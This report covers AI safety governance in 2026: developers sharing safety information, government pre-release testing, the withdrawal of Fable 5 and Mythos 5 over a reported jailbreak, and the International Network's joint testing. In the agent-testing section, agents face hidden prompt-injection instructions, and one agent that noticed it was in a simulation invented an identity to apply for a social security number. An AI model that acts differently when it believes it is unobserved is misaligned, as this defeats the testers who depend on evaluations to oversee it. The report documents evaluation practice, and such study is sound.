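Suppose an American AI company wants to give a competing developer in Britain a description of a safeguard weakness, a test set on dangerous biology, the weights of a closed model and a cheaper way to train models.

| Item | Main obstacles | Form of sharing that survives |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Safeguard weakness | Misuse before developers fix it; trade secrets about the safeguard | A private warning first, a general account after the fix |
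| (b) Biology test set | Information hazard; export controls on technology for making dangerous organisms | Scores and methods, or tests that the owner runs on the partner's model |
| (c) Model weights | Theft and misuse; trade secrets; a possible government letter | Access through an interface, or supervised testing on the owner's computers |
| (d) Cheaper training method | Trade secrets; help to a competitor | A licence, a joint research venture or publication |

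The safeguard weakness is the easiest to share because it resembles the technical warnings that US competition authorities have accepted since 2014. The 2015 law may add protection if the weakness exposes a computer system, but it gives no immunity in British courts, so the companies should still leave out release dates and business plans. If the British developer's models have the same weakness, the developer needs enough detail to reproduce the attack. Everyone else can get a summary later.

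Whether export controls apply to the test set depends more on its answers than its questions. Answers copied from textbooks are already public, so export controls don't apply to them. Unpublished advice on growing or modifying a listed pathogen could count as controlled technology, and the company would then need a licence to share it even with a close ally. The company could avoid sending the questions or answers as a file by running the test itself on the British model through an interface, though the partner would have to keep the questions out of its logs. If neither company trusts the other, a national AI institute could run the test for both.

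No published US rule specifically forbids sending the weights to Britain. The company would still be unwise to send them, because the partner could copy them, remove the safeguards or have them stolen, and no contract could undo the damage. Most safety testing needs only access to the model, with safeguards switched off where necessary. Some research requires looking inside the model, but the partner's staff could do this on the company's computers without taking a copy.

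The training method is subject to fewer security rules than the weights, but it is probably the item the company least wants to give away. Sharing it would also help the partner build stronger models without making them safer. The two companies could develop such a method together under joint research law, as long as they didn't also agree on how fast each would use it.

If the partner were instead a university or a government institute, competition law would hardly matter. If the partner were Zhipu, the Chinese developer that the United States put on its trade blacklist in January 2025, even ordinary unpublished technology covered by the regulations would need a licence. The safeguard weakness, once fixed, and the methods behind the test set could still be published.

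### Pax Silica

Allies can agree to share things with each other and withhold them from others. Pax Silica, a US-led group formed in December 2025, does this for the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, by Bean, reports that the group included 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan by June 2026. It also notes that critics find the group non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

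On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The text (in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026) commits them to protect "sensitive technologies", including knowledge that would give hostile actors a military advantage or economic leverage if it were stolen or transferred to them. The signatories also resolved to set up working groups, and the five proposed include one on supply chains and one on AI security. Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*, citing the Financial Times, reports that they will draw up a joint list of technologies to protect from Chinese influence. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

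The declaration doesn't name China, and when Pax Silica began, the State Department said it wasn't meant to isolate any one country. But VOA (2026) reported that Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groups. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that AI depends on open-source code and on factories in many countries, so excluding China would raise costs for everyone. It adds that US export controls have already helped Chinese chipmakers grow. The article also dismisses the declaration's principles as feeble, which fits badly with its warning about costs. Whether the declaration proves feeble or raises costs depends on what goes on the list.

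The list also matters for safety research because the declaration makes no exception for it, and "knowledge" is broad enough to include a test for dangerous capabilities or a method of protecting weights. Six of the ten signatories also belong to the Network, whose members test models together, so the same governments could restrict methods that their own institutes want to publish.

Signing the declaration also does not exempt a country from American controls. Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Israel all signed it. The same day, BIS issued its November chip rule, which requires licences for many exports of advanced chips to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and puts chip designers based in Israel at a disadvantage unless the US government has already approved them.

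## Government testing of company models before release

A company avoids most of these legal obstacles by letting a national AI institute test its model. Until 2026 this testing was voluntary on both sides. On 2 June 2026 the US government announced a second kind of review, in which an intelligence agency has a leading role. Ten days later the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, one of which government testers had examined before launch.

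### How a testing agreement works

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company gives the institute access to its major new models before and after release, and the two sides study the risks together.

Testers need access to the model with its safeguards reduced to see the most it can do, and with its full safeguards to measure how hard an attacker would have to work to get the same help. If a tester has only the finished product and it refuses to help with a cyberattack, the model may be incapable of helping, or the tester may not have found the right jailbreak (a technique for getting around safeguards).

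CAISI's evaluators focus on abilities that matter to national security. NIST reports that staff from other agencies can take part and that they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security. The company learns about weaknesses it could fix, but the public sees only what the institute or the company decides to publish. Outsiders therefore can't judge the quality of most of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations.

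The 2024 memoranda place few obligations on either side. They are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. A company that withheld a model, or released it before testing was finished, would break its agreement but not the law. It can also ignore the testers' findings. The institute cannot approve or block a release, and the announced terms don't require it to publish anything.

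CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI follow the same pattern. But whereas the 2024 announcement was about safety risks and how to reduce them, the 2026 announcement puts national security first and adds the aim of keeping the government informed about international competition in AI. CAISI also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the priorities of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

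Britain has similar arrangements. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) works voluntarily with OpenAI and Anthropic to inform governments about AI's risks and to help the companies secure their systems, according to its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), from the science and technology ministry (DSIT), describes the agreement as a statement of "shared intent". The agreement goes well beyond testing. Google DeepMind (2025) lists joint research with UK AISI on monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and on how AI affects people socially and emotionally.

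MeriTalk reported that the British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic joint advice on safety. Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the two companies later gave both institutes deep access to their systems. NIST (2025) credits the resulting evaluations with concrete security improvements at both companies. This is good evidence for voluntary testing, because the companies fixed problems that nobody could have forced them to fix. But the companies and the institutes chose which results to announce.

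### The 30-day window

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told several agencies to design a voluntary review with these steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the protection of government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
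2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to a first group of "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners use the model to find and fix weaknesses, especially in critical infrastructure such as banks and power grids.

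The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait considerably longer. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn companies that depend on frontier models about possible delays. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

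The threshold depends only on hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the review, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The order doesn't mention CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, which BGR notes was missing from the May draft.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

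Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order and well before the agencies had designed the review. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

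On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government did not explain its security concern in the letter. Anthropic learned that the government had heard of a jailbreak, which the company later traced to a report by researchers at Amazon.

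Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the tests that followed. The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. To find out whether this gave an attacker anything new, Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model.

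Anthropic still changed the product, working with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

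These figures all come from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing the flaw down, and the company gave no numbers for CAISI's tests. If the figures are right, the fix did little for security, because an attacker could have got the same help from a weaker model. Blocking one known technique is also weak evidence that the classifier will block the next one. Still, a government institute tested the fix before the product went back on sale, a test that a company could have refused under the 2024 agreements.

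The government restored access to Anthropic's models in stages. On 26 June it let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to partners the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not "become the long-term default". The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back.

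The order targeted foreigners, and Americans lost access as a side effect. As Anthropic described it, the order was broad enough to cover the staff of foreign institutes, including UK AISI, which had helped test Fable's safeguards weeks earlier. Anthropic mentioned no exemption for them in its statements. At the end of June, Project Glasswing's international partners and some of its American ones were still waiting for Mythos 5. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the US government's power over access a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. A foreign institute that tests American models now depends on the US government as well as the company for access, whatever it has agreed with the company.

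Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If companies build such checks, the next order could be easier to issue, because the government could cut off only foreigners and avoid complaints from American customers.

### Whether this is licensing

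On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the executive order had created a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* later agreed from the political left, calling the framework "voluntary" in name only. A company may decline a review, but it now knows that the Commerce Department can take its product off the market with a letter.

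The White House rejects this description. Under section 3(c) of the order, its provisions on frontier models cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit. A White House post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding denied that the government was overseeing AI models at all, and said "that level of government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. The legal site Just Security argues that the administration could not have made the review compulsory anyway, because the order cites no statute that would allow it and the courts would quickly step in.

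That argument is probably right about the executive order, but the government didn't need the order to withdraw Fable 5, because it used export-control law. It also didn't need a formal power to limit GPT-5.6, since OpenAI agreed to the request.

"Licensing" fairly describes the treatment of GPT-5.6, whose first users needed government approval. It fits Fable 5 less well, because Anthropic launched that model without a permit and the government pulled it three days later, which is closer to a product recall. A company might well prefer a licence, since it would learn whether it could release a product before customers depended on it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary and the worst version of licensing. It also raises the suspicion that the administration was continuing its long feud with Anthropic over the military use of Claude. The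 limits on OpenAI two weeks later count somewhat against that explanation.

The two companies were pressing the administration to write down a review process rather than decide case by case, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, provided that a statute sets out a transparent process based on technical facts.

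### A framework the public can't read

The administration says it finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August, but it has not published it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that an official told Axios the government had no duty to broadcast something merely because it was unclassified. Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. In September the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The administration later declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

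Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that groups on the left and the right want the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A large company that has read the rules can plan a launch around them without the guesswork a small company faces.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. If the hacking test were public, developers could tune their models to score just under the threshold, and hostile states could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. But the order classifies only the test and the threshold. The framework also includes the confidentiality terms for companies and the process for choosing trusted partners, and publishing those would probably not help an attacker.

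### Money, independence and goodwill

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure roughly every two hours in the third quarter of 2026. CAISI can borrow experts from other agencies, and Anthropic has promised it engineers and a significant amount of compute for testing. This help makes up for some of the shortfall, but Anthropic's part of it leaves CAISI relying on a company it is supposed to check.

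It has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three of its senior officials would work under the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

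Critics told AP that officials so close to the president might soften findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others thought the move could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Published evaluations could help reveal any interference, but the centre had stopped releasing them by August, when members of Congress began asking why.

A statute could give CAISI a secure budget, a right to see models and a duty to publish. The argument for keeping voluntary agreements is that CAISI and the companies can revise them much faster than Congress can amend a law, and NIST says it drafted the current ones with that in mind. The same flexibility has let the government change the institute's name twice and its priorities at least once in two years. Britain has funded serious testing on a larger budget without first making it compulsory, but UK AISI still depends on companies agreeing to take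 part.

Companies have reasons to agree to government testing. In the AP article, Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role remains for government testers if companies also test their own models and hire outside evaluators. One reason to involve the government is that its testers can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and hostile states, which private evaluators mostly lack. A company may also hope that cooperating will spare it a letter like the one Anthropic received, although Anthropic had cooperated.

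The events of June may also have made companies less willing to report weaknesses, because a single report of a narrow jailbreak led to the withdrawal of a product that, according to Anthropic, was available to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic is drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, partly so that governments have an agreed standard for when to act. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first criterion.

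## Joint testing by national AI institutes

Two government institutes can give the same test to the same AI model and get different scores. Nine countries and the EU work on this problem together as members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Since 2024 the Network has run three joint exercises and written a guide for evaluators. The exercises are meant to improve the tests, and their results don't establish whether any model is safe to release.

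### The Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, first met in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced it at the Seoul summit. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was the first chair, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. The members chose four areas of work: safety research, best practice in testing, common ways to interpret results, and sharing information with more of the world. In their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), they described themselves as technical organisations.

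China has never been a member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, although it attended the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called China "notable by its absence". The members can still test Chinese models whose weights are public, but they can't compare methods with the people who test those models in China.

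By the middle of 2025 the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names, and the Network considered doing the same. *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) reports that some members objected at a meeting in Vancouver that July. The members agreed to keep working together despite their governments' growing differences. At the meeting they also elected Oliver Ilott, the director of UK AISI, as the next chair. The post had been vacant since the director of the US institute resigned, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*.

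The members adopted the present name in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. Two months earlier, the head of the South Korean institute had described a different shift, telling Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, that the institutes were moving from theoretical threats posed by the models towards security risks such as malicious use. The new name fits the joint exercises better than the old one, since all three were about how to measure.

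The American position has changed more than the Network's work. At the founding meeting, Raimondo said "We can't release models that are going to endanger people", TIME reported. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026) that CAISI aims to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would keep advocating for US interests in the Network. The United States has nevertheless stayed in the Network and hosted the San Diego meeting.

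### The first two exercises

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise in October and November 2024. They tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks. For one, a set of primary-school maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in the Singaporean one (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

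The institutes then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that their software differed in how it extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how long an answer could run. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The model had been about equally good at maths in all three tests. If Singapore had worked alone, it would have had no reason to suspect its first score.

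A second benchmark tested reading comprehension and included questions that the text didn't answer. The model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. This time the gap came from different prompts rather than a mistake. The American testers wrote more detailed instructions and told the model to reason step by step, while the others gave it basic instructions. The American score is closer to the best the model can do, and the other two are closer to what a casual user would get. A safety rule for models scoring above 80 would have covered this model based on the American test but not the other two.

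Llama also did much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili than in English on the third benchmark. But the American testers had given worked examples only in English, which may have exaggerated the gap.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, published in February 2025. It tested whether the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, worked equally well in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Swahili. Members translated or checked questions in these languages and produced 6,000 new prompts for the tests.

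Another AI model graded the answers, and its grades looked fairly similar across languages. People who knew the languages checked the grades and found errors, especially in languages with little training data such as Telugu and Farsi, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The human graders disagreed among themselves and asked for more detailed marking rules. Before a separate set of hacking tests, the institutes agreed on the instructions to the model, which saved them much of the checking they had needed after the first exercise.

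### Agents in nine languages

The third exercise, completed in July 2025, was the Network's largest. It tested agents, which are AI systems that plan a task and carry it out using tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cyberattacks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results but identifies the models only by letters.

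The participating countries divided the work on fraud and leaks by language and expertise. Singapore ran the main tests. Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Australia translated the tasks and graded the results in the languages they knew. France and Kenya also contributed tasks, and Kenya's included phishing and impersonation. Australia brought in researchers from a university, a public research agency and private groups, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

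The languages were English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. There were 156 tasks in each, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts the total at about 1,500. They were of three kinds:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. To pass, the agent must refuse.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page the agent opens contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. To pass, the agent must not follow it.
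- The user asks for something harmless that is easy to do unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contains a password. To pass, the agent must leave out the password or ask the user what to do.

The tools were simulated, so no real money moved and no real passwords leaked. Model A, a large closed model, passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% by language. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, passed 23% on average, ranging from 14% to 35%. Model A did best in English, but Model B did better in French than in English. In the second exercise, which tested conversation, the best pass rates had reached about 99%.

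The low pass rates partly reflect incompetence. An agent also failed a harmless task if it refused to do it or couldn't get the tools to work, and agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks in English for practical reasons. Model B's 77% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that it behaved dangerously in 77% of cases. The French team concluded that a single pass rate for all three kinds of task was extremely hard to interpret and recommended reporting each kind separately.

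The Canadian team found a similar problem in Farsi. When the models went along with a harmful request, they often completed it in English but only got partway in Farsi. The team concluded that the models were worse at using the tools in Farsi. It expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. A tester who looked only at how much of each harmful task the models completed could have concluded that they were safer in Farsi.

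Two other models, C and D, also graded every task, and the human graders did not see their grades. Model C disagreed with the humans about 23% of the time and Model D about 28%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In most languages, the automated graders were more lenient than the humans. In one task, the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and both automated graders classed the request as harmless. In another, a grader noted that the agent had started on a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal.

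Human graders aren't a perfect standard either. They disagreed, for instance, over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The agents sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation. One invented an identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, then added that such simulations should be used responsibly. It might have refused if it had believed the application was real.

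### What changed the hacking scores

For the cybersecurity strand, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench and InterCode. In each puzzle, the agent has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench has 40 professional-level puzzles, and InterCode has 79 that proved much easier. The testers used CAISI's version of Cybench, although the United States isn't listed among the participants.

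All three institutes began with the same settings. The agent made ten attempts at each puzzle and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. It could type commands and run programs in the Python language. The institutes then changed one setting at a time, with these results:

| Setting | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | From 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no extra puzzles solved |
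| Attempts per puzzle | From 5 to 10 | Hardly any reduction in uncertainty |
| Temperature (how random the model's output is) | From 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average InterCode score fell by 39%; little effect on Model F |
| Instructions | Extra prompts to reason step by step | No significant effect |
| Tools | Command-line or Python tool removed | No significant effect; the agents found ways around it |

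The models' behavior explains why more tokens didn't help. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but it often used them to repeat itself. In 55% of its runs, consecutive reasoning steps were nearly identical. Model F gave up more often, in about 40% of its failures.

The choice of puzzles affected the results far more than any of the settings did. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of the InterCode puzzles and 10.5% of the Cybench puzzles. Chance also affected the results. On about half the InterCode puzzles, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so a single attempt would have been an unreliable measure. The strand on fraud and leaks ran each task only once per model and language, so small differences between its languages could be due to chance.

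Some failures came from the testers' own mistakes, which make a model look less dangerous than it is. A search of the InterCode records for typical error messages found signs of a fault in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one puzzle were to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. Another puzzle required a file from the internet that the agent couldn't reach. The agents could have got around many of these faults, so the search doesn't show that every one caused a failure.

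The report's detailed results show that Model E was sensitive to temperature, but its recommendations mistakenly name Model F, and UK AISI's summary repeats the error. The advice to test several temperatures before a full evaluation applies whichever model it was.

### What one country could not have learned

The Network's most useful finding is probably that institutes got different maths scores in the first exercise. An institute working alone could have rerun the test many times and got the same wrong score, with no other institute's score to compare it with.

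The other clear gain from joint testing is language expertise. Translators of an agent's tools had to decide which parts of the code a programmer in each country would write in their own language. Kenya's tasks mentioned M-Pesa, a mobile payment service, and the Hindi translators replaced it with an Indian equivalent. A single country could hire translators, but it would struggle to find people for nine languages who also understood AI testing.

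The case for joint testing is weaker in the cybersecurity strand. Any well-funded institute could have varied the token limit or found the misnamed file by itself. Working together mainly let the members share the labour, with Canada, Kenya and South Korea helping to analyse the records.

### From the exercises to a guide

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement, among them that evaluators should state their aims in advance, report uncertainty and let others repeat their work. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists five questions on which the members had not agreed:

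- Should a test start from a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm?
- What should evaluators do first when money and time are short?
- Which details should they keep secret?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test a whole AI system, as opposed to the model inside it?

By July, three members had published answers to some of these questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France advised starting with cheap tests and asking which results would change a decision. Canada argued for being open about methods but withholding dangerous test questions and jailbreaks. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. Individual institutes wrote these papers, and the Network as a whole hasn't adopted them.

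The members completed their first guide the same month, when they met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is for independent evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can grade. It takes them through these steps:

1. Decide why you are testing and define exactly what you want to measure.
2. Choose a benchmark that measures it, and check that it isn't too easy or already in the model's training data.
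3. Plan the test, including the instructions to the model and the scoring.
4. Adjust the instructions and settings until the model performs at the level you want to measure, which evaluators call elicitation.
5. Write the code, run a small trial, then run the full test and keep complete records.
6. Read the records for bugs, cheating, refusals and signs that the model knew it was in a test.

The guide's most specific advice, for the fourth step, is to split the questions into three groups. Evaluators who fit their instructions to the same questions they use for the final score can end up with a score that is too high. With 100 questions, an evaluator might use 3 to explore, 72 to adjust the settings and 25 for the final score, without looking at those 25 beforehand.

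The guide repeats several lessons from the exercises. It tells evaluators to record every setting, compare automated grades with human ones on a sample, and look for faults in the test environment. It also shows that such lessons can quickly become outdated. The third exercise found that agents gained almost nothing from a larger token budget, though its report warned that more capable models might differ. The guide cites later UK AISI work in which larger budgets did raise success rates on hacking tasks.

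The guide doesn't cover agents, attacks on a model's safeguards, how likely a model is to misbehave, or whether a model helps a person more than an internet search would. It also doesn't explain how to write new tests or interpret results. The Network's largest exercise was about agents, but the guide mostly refers readers elsewhere for advice on them. The members plan to give particular attention to agents next. The guide is of limited use for pre-release testing because governments want to know about safeguards, misbehaviour and how much a model helps people before a dangerous model is released.

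There is little public evidence yet that evaluators follow the guide, which is too recent to have had much effect. Companies do read the Network's research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites joint testing led by Singapore's institute as evidence that safety training can weaken outside English, but this uses the exercises' findings rather than the guide. Two months after the guide appeared, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that outside evaluators still had no uniform set of rules. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that testing becomes less accurate as it moves from single models to systems of several agents.

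### Partnerships between two countries

Members also make agreements in pairs, which can cover information they wouldn't give to all ten. Britain and Canada renewed theirs on 13 October 2026. It dates from May 2024 and links the two countries' institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three kinds of work:

- The two governments will develop compatible security standards, so that each can recognise practices the other has approved.
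- They will share more information, using the channels of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) for sensitive reports.
- Their institutes will regularly compare what they know about new models, risks and testing methods.

The Five Eyes channels are the main thing this partnership adds to the Network. Six of the Network's ten members don't belong to the alliance, so it would be difficult to discuss a newly found weakness in a power grid with the whole Network. The announcement is less definite about staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which the two sides will only "explore", and it mentions no budget or deadline.

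Britain signed a similar agreement with Australia in May 2026 that also makes staff exchanges possible, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Khan's *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement* (2026) reports another between the Canadian and South Korean institutes in July. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that in April the British technology secretary said she wanted to work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She added that this shouldn't be seen as weakening ties with the United States.

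Britain can't replace those ties, because most of the models it wants to test are American, and coordinating the Network gives it no right to test another member's models. In autumn 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold unreleased models from UK AISI until US authorities had judged them secure. The administration later reversed this after British lobbying, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. When reporters asked how long the new arrangement would last, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be realistic about permanence.

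### Old models and voluntary advice

The Network doesn't test the newest models. Llama 3.1 was four months old when the first exercise ended, and the exercise's maths and reading tests were already too easy to separate good models from better ones. The institutes knew this, but they wanted to compare their procedures. An old open-weight model suits that purpose because every member can run the same copy without asking a company or sharing a secret. Members test newer models in smaller groups, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3.

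This division of work is sensible as long as the lessons carry over to stronger models. The parsing error in the first exercise could occur with any model, but the finding about token limits didn't carry over. A tester who relied on it could have underestimated a newer model's hacking ability. The Network would reduce this risk by repeating parts of its exercises every few months on a recent open-weight model, which wouldn't need any company's permission.

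The Network is also slow. Before its first meeting, CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* urged the members to set objectives, deliverables and timelines. The members took 20 months from the founding meeting to complete a guide to the simplest kind of evaluation. AI agents went from a novelty to everyday use in that time, though ten governments with different budgets and interests could hardly have moved as fast as a company.

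The Network's advice is not binding. According to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, 2026), about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for such a body in October 2026 because they think voluntary commitments aren't enough. It would set standards for the whole industry, keep a register of serious incidents, and oversee how developers contain AI systems that can hack. The Network does none of this, and its members would probably have found it harder to agree on a guide if it had been binding. The United States, for example, takes part to promote its own approach.

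Finlay (2026), who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, takes a more favourable view in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. She calls the Network one of the most tangible policy innovations to come out of the AI summits, and proposes linking it to the UN's scientific panel on AI so that more countries have a say in what evaluators measure. Finlay and the scientists are asking for different things, and both could be right. A body with legal powers would need tests that produce the same results in every country, and governments work on these together mainly through the Network. Such a body would also have to decide which results should stop a release, which the Network's guide doesn't cover.

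## Companies sharing safety information with each other

A trick that gets past one AI model's safeguards often works on a competitor's model too, so the company that discovers it can help protect other companies' users by telling those companies about it. Six American companies have had an agreement for sharing such discoveries since March 2025. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also tested each other's models.

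### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

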